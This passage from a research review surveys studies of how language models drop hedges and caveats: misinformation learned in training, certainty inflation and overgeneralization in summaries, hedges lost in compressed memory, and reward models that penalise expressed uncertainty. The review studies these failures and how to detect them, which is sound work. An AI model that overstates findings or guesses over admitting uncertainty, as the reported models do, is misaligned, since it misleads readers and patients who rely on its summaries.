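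However, the experiment tested only one claim. After a commenter objected, the experimenter agreed that the result came largely from differences in phrasing, or from the model learning to reject that particular claim. Any mention of athletics or medals in the warning seemed to make a significant difference. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that fiction authors or experts work as warnings, but it suggests that a warning may need to mention the claim's subject. Even that may not be enough for plausible claims, since Slocum and colleagues' detailed disclaimers barely affected them.

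A study of real misinformation comes closer to testing the hypothesis because it changes the wording of the claim itself. During the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, police in New South Wales announced that 183 people had faced legal action, including 24 charged with deliberately lighting fires. Facebook posts misreported this as more than 180 arrests for arson. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on the misleading posts, corrected versions of them, or neutral text. In the main test, the relevant passages made up 1.76 percent of the training tokens. The models then wrote summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires.

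Copies trained on the misleading posts claimed that police had arrested people for arson in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, and others mentioned 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so a search for 183 would have missed most of the false answers.

Tian and Rizoiu next varied the number and the wording separately, and collected 12 answers for each combination.

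| Wording in the training passages | Number | Answers claiming arrests for arson |
|---|---|---|
| Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 24 | 0 of 12 |
| Charged over alleged deliberately lit fires | 183 | 0 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 24 | 7 of 12 |
| Arrested for arson | 183 | 8 of 12 |

Models trained on the careful wording described the 24 people as charged over fires allegedly lit deliberately in at least half of their answers, and one of the published examples kept the word "alleged". Models trained on the arrest wording never gave this description. So a model can learn a qualification when the qualification is part of the claim. "Alleged" works like the "may" in the drug X sentence, because the model has to predict it whenever it predicts the claim.

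This is the best available support for the idea that keeping qualifications would help, but it is a small test of one story. "Charged with arson" and "arrested for arson" also report different facts as well as differing in caution, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of hedging. A more informative version would compare "drug X may lower blood pressure" with "drug X lowers blood pressure", and vary the distance between the claim and the caveat about the 40 adults.

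Developers can also train a model to produce the correction itself. In *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models*, Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on pairs of false claims and corrections, which made up 5 to 10 percent of the training tokens. This raised the models' rate of rejecting misinformation by 30 percentage points across four model families. The result is consistent with Penman's finding about the teacher's answers, although the improvement may depend on users asking about claims in a similar format.

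### Repetition and later corrections

Hedged and unhedged versions of a claim usually appear in different documents on the web, so it matters how models combine them. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, studied this with continued pretraining, which is further next-token training of an existing model on new text. They used models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and 52 well-established facts, each paired with a plausible false answer. Both versions appeared in the training text as news, forum posts, encyclopaedia entries, social media posts and academic prose, and the researchers varied the share of false versions.

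When 10 percent of the texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 percent when half the texts were false, and to more than 55 percent when at least 90 percent were. Excluding answers that matched neither version, the share of false answers roughly followed the share of false texts, as the training loss would predict. Enough repetition of the false versions could override what the models had learned before.

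The proportion of ambiguous answers stayed fairly steady, usually between 25 and 35 percent, so conflicting text moved the models from one answer to the other without making them noticeably less decisive. Preferences for individual facts also tended to flip suddenly. If the same happens with hedges, a model trained on both flat and cautious statements about drug X would not learn a moderately cautious version. But these texts contained only the chosen facts, whereas in real pretraining any one claim makes up a tiny fraction of the data.

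Repetition matters for text in a prompt too. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that models given conflicting statements prefer the more credible source, but repeating a statement can reverse this preference.

A later correction may only partly undo the damage. In another experiment, Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities and then trained them on the correct ones. The models preferred the correct capital in at least 96 percent of direct comparisons. But when the researchers used the models' answers to a series of yes-or-no questions to choose among eight cities, they got the right capital only 10.8 percent of the time, less often than by random guessing. The same method was right 88.4 percent of the time for models that had never learned the false capitals.

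The damage was much smaller when the false statements had appeared alongside the true ones, with 82.7 percent of choices right after the correction. That is closer to the web, where some copies of a claim usually keep the hedge. But a model that gives the right caveat when asked about the drug X trial might still ignore it when recommending a treatment.

### Why models know that famous fiction is fiction

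Language models treat Harry Potter as fictional, even though novels rarely remind readers on every page that their events are invented. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) measured this by having models complete the sentence "It is" with "real" or "fictional". Qwen3-14B gave Harry Potter a 1 percent chance of being real. Models can therefore learn from ordinary training that a story is fictional, so a general inability to learn that something is untrue doesn't explain why attached warnings fail.

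One likely difference is that facts about fiction appear in many forms. Reviews, biographies of authors and articles about films treat Harry Potter as a character, and a model must predict all that text. Slocum and colleagues found that models were more likely to use a claim in other contexts after training on varied documents. But they put much the same disclaimer before thousands of otherwise varied documents. By this reasoning, a hundred articles discussing the small size of the drug X trial would teach a model more than the same caveat at the top of a hundred copied pages. No experiment appears to have compared the two.

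The stage of training could also matter. Nutter and colleagues trained the post-trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents that had nothing to do with Harry Potter, and the probability it gave that he was real rose from 1 to 55 percent. When they instead trained the base model on the documents and added the resulting weight changes to the post-trained model, the probability rose only to 25 percent. Finetuning a post-trained model can evidently make it worse at separating fact from fiction in general, which might make it less able to use a notice that a document is fictional.

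In a further test, they trained a model on the documents before post-training, then did the post-training themselves. Its belief in unrelated made-up entities was only 5 percentage points higher than that of a comparable model not trained on the documents. Training earlier therefore avoided most of the side effects, but the model still believed in the entities in the documents about as strongly as the finetuned models did. Since those documents carried no warnings, it remains unknown whether models absorb warnings better in pretraining.

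Famous fiction also conflicts with much of what a model learns elsewhere. Flying broomsticks contradict physics textbooks, as does an inverse cube law of gravity, and disclaimers did reduce belief in egregious claims of that kind. The claim that drug X lowers blood pressure has no such conflict. It is plausible and may well be true, so a model would have to learn the claim's limits from the caveats alone, and attached warnings had the least effect on plausible claims.

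## Whether models drop hedges when they summarize and rewrite

When someone pastes the drug X trial report into a chatbot and asks for a summary, the model doesn't need to remember any hedges or caveats, because they are in its prompt. Researchers can compare the summary with the report without knowing whether drug X works or how confident the model is. In these comparisons, models often change how certain a claim sounds, more often making it sound more certain than less, and many also make claims broader. However, every model tested had been through post-training, so the results alone can't show which stage of training is responsible.

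### Measuring a change in certainty

Belem and colleagues measure "certainty distortion", the share of rewrites whose certainty differs from that of the source. The measure counts both increases and decreases in certainty.

Scoring each text separately can miss small differences, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 mini, an OpenAI model, compare the two unlabelled texts directly and judge which one conveyed its main finding more confidently. The possible verdicts were that one text was clearly more confident, that one was slightly more confident, or that there was no clear difference. The model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The researchers kept the weaker verdict if both favoured the same text, and counted a tie if they favoured different texts.

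Suppose a model rewrites "In 40 adults, drug X may lower blood pressure" as "Drug X lowers blood pressure". The judge might call the rewrite clearly more confident in one order and slightly more confident in the other. The pair would score +1 on a scale from −2 to +2 and count as inflated. If the rewrite had kept "may" and dropped only "in 40 adults", the judge would probably have seen no clear difference, because the question covers only confidence, not scope.

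The judge matched the average opinion of 129 human raters better than a typical rater did, but the rank correlations were only 0.47 and 0.34. Its judgment of any one rewrite is therefore not very reliable, and the rates below are more informative.

### How often models change the certainty of a sentence

Belem and colleagues used 397 sentences reporting findings from scientific papers and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports, half of them chosen because they expressed uncertainty. Five models paraphrased both sets. They also rewrote the scientific findings as a *New York Times* journalist might and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. The last two columns show the number of times each model raised certainty divided by the number of times it lowered it.

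| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified | Raised ÷ lowered, science | Raised ÷ lowered, X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% | 0.9 | 3.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% | 2.0 | 1.9 |
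| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Models usually raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it. But on scientific text, GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 raised and lowered it about equally often. Llama 3.3 also lowered the certainty of X-ray findings more often than it raised it.

One paper concluded that vitamin D and circuit training "would have positive effects" on abdominal fat in a group of elderly women. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote in its paraphrase that the programme "significantly reduced" abdominal fat. In the news task, three of the five models changed "provide evidence that" to "have discovered" when reporting a finding about regrowing tissue. GPT-5.4 nano kept the original phrase.

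Most of the changes were small. When the researchers counted only pairs in which one text was clearly more confident, distortion in the news task fell to between 4.3 and 15.6 percent, so the 75 percent figure is a poor guide to how often a reader would be seriously misled. Even by this stricter count, four of the five models inflated confidence more often than they deflated it.

Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the scientific findings with the most certain quarter. They did this because random changes in wording would also tend to strengthen weak claims and weaken strong ones, since a very tentative sentence has little room to become more tentative. All the models except GPT-5.4 nano raised certainty in 50 to 75 percent of the least certain findings, but lowered it in only 20 to 50 percent of the most certain ones. Claude and Gemini also strengthened about a fifth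 of the most certain findings.

The results don't depend entirely on using GPT-5.4 mini as the judge. An older kind of classifier, which scores each text separately, gave lower distortion rates (29 to 42 percent for news rewrites by the same five models) but similar differences between tasks.

### Whole abstracts and reports

People more often ask for a summary of a document than for a paraphrase of one sentence. Belem and colleagues had models paraphrase 500 abstracts published in 2020 or summarize each in a sentence. The judge matched each claim in the output to its source, then compared their certainty. Models changed the certainty of 15 to 25 percent of the matched claims, a lower rate than for single sentences. But the changes were far more one-sided, with increases in certainty 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. For full X-ray reports, models changed the certainty of only 2 to 5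 percent of sentences. Belem and colleagues call these results initial evidence because they haven't checked the matching step against human judgements.

A summary can also omit a claim rather than overstate it. *Possible or Definite?* (2026), a benchmark for clinical text, scores the two separately. It first checks whether a possible diagnosis still appears in a handoff summary or patient-friendly version, then whether the text expresses the same level of uncertainty about it.

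If scientists use models to polish their abstracts, hedges might become rarer in published work. *SciZoom* (2026) compares machine-learning abstracts from before and after language models came into wide use. Hedges fell by 22.8 percent, from 1.88 to 1.45 per 1,000 words, while assertive words such as "demonstrate" and "outperform" hardly changed. This is consistent with models removing hedges, but the study doesn't identify which abstracts were written or edited with a model. According to the count Thelwall cites, hedging in *Science* was already declining before 2021, so part of the fall may continue an older trend.

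Summaries of speech show a different pattern. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa, 2026) used a small model to summarize the transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos. The summaries had lower rates of both tentative and certain words than the transcripts. Most of the lost hedges were conversational, such as "maybe" and "I feel that", which often reflect a speaker's hesitation more than the strength of the evidence.

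Those losses may still matter, because a second model classified 63 of the 64 misleading videos correctly from the full transcripts but only 32 from the summaries. Wake and colleagues suggest that summarizing made the misleading videos seem more coherent and authoritative. The summaries also lost emotional and social language, so increased certainty alone doesn't explain the errors.

### Larger models and repeated rewriting

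Belem and colleagues tested whether larger models paraphrase more faithfully, using the tasks that had produced the most distortion in each field. The table shows the results for news rewrites. The last column is the total distortion minus the share of rewrites that raised certainty.

| Model | Raised certainty | Lowered certainty |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 23.2% | 21.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15.1% | 24.4% |
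| GPT-5.4 | 15.1% | 31.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.6% | 25.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.1% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.7% | 24.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 48.6% | 26.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 49.9% | 19.6% |

The larger Claude models inflated certainty less often, while the larger Gemini model did so about as often as the smaller one. GPT-5.4 was an exception to the general tendency to inflate certainty, lowering it about twice as often as it raised it. But when paraphrasing X-ray findings, GPT-5.4 raised certainty in 16.2 percent of cases and lowered it in only about 3 percent.

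Developers all rely heavily on public web text, although their exact mixtures are secret. If models dropped hedges mainly because that text is missing qualifications, models from different developers should show the same tendency on the same task. The differences between them suggest that developers' choices, in selecting data or in post-training, have a large effect.

Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output, up to five times in a row. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first paraphrase. With X-ray findings, inflation kept growing, and for Claude Haiku 4.5 it rose from 20 percent after one paraphrase to 40 percent after five. Deflation stayed roughly constant. In one chain, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" became "may be present" and then "are present".

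X-ray sentences may be more prone to this because they have about three times as many epistemic markers per 100 words as the scientific findings, though the researchers didn't test that explanation separately. The result adds to the earlier concern about rephrased training data, because small changes can accumulate even when each paraphrase looks acceptable.

### Asking a model to preserve certainty

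Explicit instructions reduced distortion but did not eliminate it. Belem and colleagues added three instructions to the scientific tasks, one after another: preserve the meaning, don't hallucinate, and preserve the degree of certainty. With all three, average distortion across the models fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news rewrites.

The first two instructions reduced inflation and deflation about equally. The third made the two roughly balanced, so the rewrites were on average no longer more certain than their sources, but about 40 percent still differed from their source in one direction or the other. This balance does little to help a patient who reads only one summary of the drug X trial. Belem and colleagues suggest having a second model compare each rewrite with its source and reject any that change the level of certainty.

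In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), Abdulhai, White and colleagues asked models to revise essays that people had written in 2021. The models significantly changed the meaning even when told to edit only the grammar. In a separate study with human participants, extensive use of a model led to nearly 70 percent more essays that stayed neutral on the question. Models can evidently make writing either less or more committed, depending on the kind of claim.

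### What causes the shifts

Random sampling is unlikely to explain the distortion. In the main tests, models sampled from among their more likely next tokens. When Belem and colleagues made them always choose the most likely one, distortion rose by 9 to 20 percent, and most of the additional changes increased certainty. This fits the earlier arithmetic for "may", in which favouring likely tokens makes a minority hedge even rarer. It suggests that the models assign higher probability to the stronger wording, but both pretraining and post-training shape those probabilities.

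Shortening explains part of the effect. Hedges are easy to cut, and shorter rewrites were more likely to inflate certainty. But news rewriting still had a significant effect after the researchers controlled for length and similarity in meaning. Several models raised certainty in about 45 to 55 percent of the news rewrites that were within one word of their source's length.

Another possibility is that a model strengthens claims it already believes. If repeated exposure to bare statements had made a model sure that drug X works, it might drop the "may" from a claim that the drug may work. Belem and colleagues asked the models how far they supported or opposed each scientific claim and compared the answers with the changes in certainty. They found no meaningful relationship (a rank correlation of about −0.1). This counts against the idea that belief in particular claims causes models to overstate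 certainty, at least as far as models can report their beliefs. The models may still have learned unqualified phrasing as a general habit.

Models could have picked up such a habit from science journalism, where writers often exaggerate causal claims. As a rough check, the researchers applied the same judge to news sentences that people had written about the same findings. These sentences distorted certainty in 23.9 percent of cases, about half the rate of the most faithful model in the news task. This suggests that models do more than copy the average news style.

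The comparison has weaknesses, however. The journalists had more context than the models and different aims. The researchers also kept only findings whose news versions closely matched them in content, which probably lowered the human rate, but they did not filter the models' rewrites this way. The result also depends on the measure, since Wührl and colleagues' annotators saw certainty change in 60 percent of the pairs they compared, which included tweets as well as news. A fair test would give journalists and models the same sentences and the same instructions.

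The difference between fields is also suggestive. Scientific findings are general claims, and a model may have seen similar ones many times in pretraining, whereas an X-ray finding concerns a single patient. Belem and colleagues propose that models may replace a scientist's careful wording with a familiar, firmer version, and have less to draw on when the claim is about a patient they know nothing about. That is close to the hypothesis about lost qualifications. But radiologists also have established conventions for expressing doubt, which a model could have learned to follow.

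The researchers treat both pretraining and post-training as possible causes, since post-training may reward decisive answers. Their experiments can't separate the two. Doing so would require giving the same rewriting task to a base model and to the assistant made from it, with worked examples in the prompt to define the task for the base model.

### Summaries that make a claim broader

A summary can keep every hedge and still apply a finding to too many people. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee tested ten models on 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, collecting 4,900 summaries in all. They coded a conclusion as generalized if it met any of three conditions:

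- It was a generic, a present-tense statement about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective".
- It put a past-tense result into the present tense.
- It recommended an action.

They judged each summary only against the original text, so a summary that went beyond it counted as an overgeneralization even if later research had proved the broader claim.

In one example, an abstract reported that two particular doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary described the drug as an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease, omitting the caveats about dose, duration and comparison with placebo.

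The table shows results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a generalized conclusion. Each figure is the number of summaries with a generalized conclusion minus 20. A dash means the researchers did not test that combination.

| Model | Plain request | Asked to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14 | 17 | 26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 30 | 30 | 36 |
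| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 21 | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B | 31 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| Claude 2 | −1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20 | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |

Newer models tended to do worse, with ChatGPT-4.5 the main exception. Peters and Chin-Yee also single out the Claude models, whose summaries did not differ significantly from the abstracts. This is convincing for Claude 2 but less so for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which produced 40 generalized summaries, compared with 41 for ChatGPT-4.5. The difference from the abstracts was just significant for ChatGPT-4.5 (p = 0.047) and just short of significance for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (p = 0.064). The number of generalized summaries also rose with each Claude version. All the models tested date from March 2025 or earlier, so later models may not follow the trend.

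Telling a model not to introduce inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee speculate that mentioning inaccuracies made them more likely, much as people told not to think of something think of it more. In Belem and colleagues' tests, by contrast, general instructions about meaning and hallucination helped a little, and with the instruction that named certainty, changes in certainty no longer leaned in one direction. Naming the exact property to preserve may work better than asking for accuracy, though no one appears to have tried to prevent generalized conclusions with an instruction such as "keep the number and kind of participants".

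Temperature also had opposite effects in the two studies. Peters and Chin-Yee found that setting it to 0 instead of 0.7 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent. In Belem and colleagues' tests, lowering the temperature increased certainty distortion. The studies used different models, and neither measured both outcomes on the same summaries. Lowering the temperature may therefore help a summary keep details about who was studied, such as "40 adults", but make it more likely to lose hedges such as "may".

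A version of the drug X example shows how far the two measures can differ. Suppose the source sentence is "In 40 adults, drug X may have lowered blood pressure". This version uses the past tense because the coding scheme would probably treat "may lower" as already generalized.

| Rewrite | Certainty | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| In 40 adults, drug X lowered blood pressure. | Raised | Same |
| Drug X may lower blood pressure. | About the same | Broader |
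| Drug X lowers blood pressure. | Raised | Broader |
| Patients with high blood pressure should take drug X. | Hard to compare, since the finding is gone | Broader |

Expert human writers overgeneralized much less than the models. For 100 of the medical articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, which doctors write for other doctors. These summaries were no more likely than the articles to contain generalized conclusions. For summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, the odds of containing such conclusions were nearly five times those for the human summaries. The gap would probably have been smaller if the human summaries had come from university press officers, who have more reason to promote a finding.

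Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that models may have learned overgeneralization from their training text, since scientists often generalize beyond their evidence. They also suggest that tuning models to be helpful may favour broad, confident statements. The large differences between successive models fit the second explanation better, unless the training text changed just as much.

### How people and models read generic statements

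Some of these overgeneralizations look trivial, such as a summary in the study that changed "was associated with" to "is associated with". Whether this change matters depends on how readers interpret it. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Generics in science communication* with 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate or professional degrees. Participants rated conclusions from psychology and medicine on five-point scales. Each conclusion appeared as a generic ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests"). The researchers also collected 50 responses each from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

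Across all the groups, readers rated past-tense versions 0.36 points lower than generics for how widely the finding applied, and hedged versions 0.30 points lower. Changing the tense thus affected readers' interpretation about as much as hedging did. Readers found past-tense claims slightly more credible than generics, and hedged claims slightly less credible. A writer who wants to be both careful and convincing might do better to report what happened in the trial than to add a hedge.

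Psychologists and biomedical researchers thought generic conclusions applied less widely than laypeople did. A scientist who writes "drug X lowers blood pressure" may expect readers to supply limits that lay readers don't. ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek rated generic conclusions as applying even more widely than laypeople did, by 0.25 and 0.53 points, and as more credible, by 1.05 and 0.69 points. These ratings are consistent with models treating a bare claim as strong evidence, but they are patterns in the models' responses, and 50 chats with one model are not comparable to 50 people.

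The researchers then asked which of four wordings would best report a statistically significant finding of medium size. 64 percent of the people chose "this study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and 6 percent chose the generic "XYZ is an effective treatment". ChatGPT-5 chose the generic wording 52 percent of the time, often explaining that it was direct and easy for non-experts to use. There was no source text to compress, so saving space can't explain this preference.

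DeepSeek's answers were closer to the human ones, with 56 percent for "this study suggests". But the DeepSeek model that Peters and Chin-Yee had tested earlier was among those that overgeneralized most. A model's stated preference for careful wording evidently doesn't reliably predict how carefully it summarizes.

### Hedges lost in compressed memory

Some AI assistants store facts from past conversations and retrieve them later. To save space, a language model condenses each conversation into short entries. A hedge lost from an entry is harder to recover than one lost from a summary, because the assistant may no longer have the original conversation to check.

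*Manufactured Confidence* (Kwon, 2026) tested two products of this kind, mem0 and LangMem, on ten tentative remarks that a colleague named Alice had become an administrator. Both stored all ten as flat statements of fact. A simpler system that kept the original wording preserved the hedge every time, so the hedges were lost in the rewriting, not in storage or retrieval. But ten remarks on one subject can't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

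In *FACTWASH*, Kwon (2026) examined memory entries that a human labeller had judged misleading, to find out where such losses are common. Of 20 entries from conversations full of hearsay, 11 (55 percent) had lost a hedge, source, negation or limit on scope. Of 29 entries from business emails, only 2 (7 percent) had. Nearly all the other email entries were false or merely inferred. One said that two people worked together, which was inferred from an email asking them both for a report.

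These percentages are shares of the bad entries, so they don't mean that 55 percent of all entries from hearsay lost their uncertain status. Kwon also built the conversations to contain hearsay, which makes 55 percent an upper limit for that kind of material. Kwon's later paper repeats the figures as shares of all entries, dropping the condition that they cover only the bad ones.

*FACTWASH* is also the name of a program that compares each entry with its source and flags missing qualifications, mainly by searching for known words. Given the trial's sentence and the entry "Drug X lowers blood pressure", it should flag the missing "may". It does not check whether the entry makes a broader claim than the source, so it could miss the loss of "in 40 adults". The program also illustrates why lists of hedges are never complete. After Kwon added forty phrases to catch a set of difficult examples,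 the share it caught rose from 25 to 92 percent, but it caught only 14 percent of a new set of similar examples.

Kwon also tested language models as checkers, showing two Claude models real entries with their sources and asking whether each entry would mislead a later reader. The smaller model missed 14 of the 20 entries that the human labeller had flagged, and the larger one missed half. In their explanations, the models often noted that the entry had captured the core fact. A model judge needs to be asked directly about certainty, as in Belem and colleagues' study, because it can miss a dropped hedge when asked only about general accuracy.

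In a further test, mem0 stored eight entries from ten hearsay remarks, and the program flagged five of those entries. mem0 turned "Rumor has it Alice now has admin access" into a plain statement that she had been promoted, and added an approximate date that nobody had mentioned. About one flag in four is a false alarm, so the count of five is only rough.

### Whether explicit labels help

If models drop hedges because they look like optional phrasing, writing a hedge as separate information might protect it. Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, tested this with 60 invented claims, each written in two versions with the same content. For a claim about drug X, one version would put the qualification in brackets, as in "Drug X lowers blood pressure (per a trial of 40 adults; unconfirmed)". The other would put it on labelled lines below the claim, "SOURCE: a trial of 40 adults" and "CERTAINTY: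 unconfirmed".

Two models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compressed each note together with seven unrelated ones into a total of 25 or 12 words. Another model, without access to the original, classified the claim in the result as stated as fact, qualified, or missing. With Haiku, the qualification survived in 30.3 percent of the labelled notes and 14.4 percent of the bracketed ones. With Sonnet, the figures were 56.1 and 40.8 percent. Labels preserved the qualification more often than brackets for 37 claims and less often for 2 with Haiku, and more often for 30 and less often for 8 with Sonnet.

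Kwon had written most of these claims after a smaller test found no clear effect, and so may have chosen examples that happened to work. Kwon therefore wrote 60 more claims, published a prediction, and ran the test again on Haiku. The result was almost the same, 28.6 percent against 13.1 percent.

Some of the improvement came from keeping claims that the model would otherwise have left out. With the 25-word limit, Haiku left out 45 percent of the labelled claims, compared with 52 percent of the bracketed ones. It stored 11 percent of the labelled claims as bare fact, compared with 28 percent of the bracketed ones.

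The labelled notes were slightly longer than the bracketed ones, so Kwon also tried padding the bracketed notes with an irrelevant sentence, which did not help. Adding labels helped both models by about 10 to 13 percentage points compared with the same lines unlabelled. Stating the qualification in a full sentence helped Haiku about as much but made almost no difference to Sonnet. A format that works well for one model may therefore work poorly for another, even one from the same developer.

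The experiment used extremely tight space limits, and the benefit was small when the limits were looser. Labels also worked less well when sources disagreed. If one trial found that drug X worked and another found that it didn't, a single line for the source would have to include both results, and the model would again have a clause it could easily shorten.

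## How post-training changes expressed confidence

Every model in the summarizing tests had gone through both pretraining and post-training, so those tests could not separate their effects. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it separates them better, because the two models share their pretraining. Any difference between them must come from post-training or from how researchers prompted them.

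Post-training usually starts with instruction tuning, which is next-token training on example requests and good replies. Preference training follows, and its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the assistant directly on these choices, without a separate reward model.

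The strongest form of the rival explanation is that pretraining gives a model roughly accurate confidence and the ability to express doubt, and post-training damages both. Annotators mark down hedged answers, reward models learn to do the same, and answers that admit ignorance earn no credit on benchmarks. Calibration suffers because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues, developers train for what they measure and generally don't measure calibration. If this is right, assistants would write "drug X lowers blood pressure" even if every health site in the pretraining data had written "may lower".

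### How often assistants hedge

The best-known evidence comes from older models. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models available in 2023, including versions of GPT, Llama 2 and Claude. With a plain prompt, about 5 percent of answers contained an epistemic marker. The share rose to 16 percent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, and to 65 percent when it asked the models to express their certainty.

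Averaged over all the prompts except the plain one, 20 percent of answers contained a booster and 14 percent contained a hedge. Answers with boosters were right more often than answers with hedges (53 percent compared with 32 percent), but 47 percent of the confident answers were still wrong.

The many answers with no marker also matter, because readers tend to trust them. The researchers showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities and the opening words of an AI system's answer, then asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People relied on the answer nearly 90 percent of the time when the opening contained a booster, and about as often when it was plain, such as "The answer is". When the opening contained a hedge, they chose to look the answer up about 90 percent of the time. This was a small trivia game with American participants, but it suggests that a model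 can overclaim without using a booster. Readers may take "Drug X lowers blood pressure" to be about as certain as "Drug X definitely lowers blood pressure".

In another version of the game, new players saw 50 complete answers and got feedback on each decision. Early on, one group saw five wrong answers with boosters, and another saw five right answers with needless hedges. The unwarranted boosters did more lasting harm. Once the markers became reliable, the first group averaged 86 percent and the second 98 percent.

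Newer assistants seem to hedge more often, but their hedges are still a poor guide to their errors. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7 percent of their wrong answers and 11.1 percent of their right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time and unhedged answers 40 percent, so a reader could not safely assume that an unhedged answer was right. The evidence for a rise in hedging is rough, because the 2023 tests used different questions and a different coding scheme.

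The same study tested whether models stated their assumptions. Some questions omitted information needed to identify what they were about, so models had to guess to answer them. Only 27 of 471 attempted answers (5.7 percent) stated the assumption or mentioned the missing context. For example, a model leaves out this kind of caveat if it is asked whether "the drug" works and answers for drug X without saying so.

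### Which stage favours certainty

Zhou and colleagues gave the same prompts to three models from the GPT-3 family to find out where the boosters came from: a base model, an instruction-tuned one and one trained with RLHF. They also compared base Llama 2 models with their chat versions. The base and instruction-tuned models used more hedges than boosters, while the models trained with RLHF used more boosters than hedges.

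The rival explanation predicts this pattern, which counts somewhat against the version of the hypothesis in which web text teaches models to prefer emphatic language. However, the prompts mostly asked for markers of certainty or uncertainty, and web text full of claims without such markers would mainly teach a model to leave them out. A base model could prefer "may" to "certainly" when asked for one of them and still use neither in ordinary prose.

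The researchers next tested a public reward model by giving it questions about capital cities, paired with answer openings such as "I think it's". Plain openings received an average score of 4.03, those with boosters 0.82 and those with hedges −1.86. Scoring openings is a rather artificial test, but the penalty for hedging was large.

The preference data used to train that reward model show a much weaker tendency. Hedges appeared in 5.02 percent of the rejected texts and 4.47 percent of the chosen ones, and boosters in 2.95 percent of the rejected texts and 2.72 percent of the chosen ones. Annotators therefore seem to have disliked hedges without particularly liking boosters. However, writers tend to hedge when they know less, so some of the difference in hedging may reflect a dislike of weak answers, which these counts don't separate from a dislike of hedges.

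*One Bias After Another* (2026) tests reward models on complete answers, comparing direct answers with versions that express uncertainty, such as "I'm not entirely sure". A good reward model should score a wrong answer higher if it is hedged, but all the models tested scored the direct version significantly higher. Their accuracy also fell by an average of 22.6 percent when the correct answer was the hedged one. This is strong evidence of an incentive to avoid hedging, but it doesn't show how much an assistant's wording changes in response.

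### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Grading can discourage a model from expressing uncertainty even when graders don't dislike hedges. Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model thinks there is a 5 percent chance that the drug X trial had 40 participants, guessing "40" scores 0.05 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under such grading, whatever the model believes about the correct answer.

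They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its scoring guide, admitting ignorance might still score lower than an answer rated fair despite false statements. Developers who choose training methods by these scores would tend to favour models that guess.

This argument applies more directly to abstaining than to hedging. A grader may well accept "probably 40" as a correct answer. If it does, the hedge doesn't affect the score, and the model has no incentive either to hedge in the right places or to stop hedging. Kalai and colleagues also analyse incentives without training models under different grading schemes, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

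### Calibrated probabilities, unhedged prose

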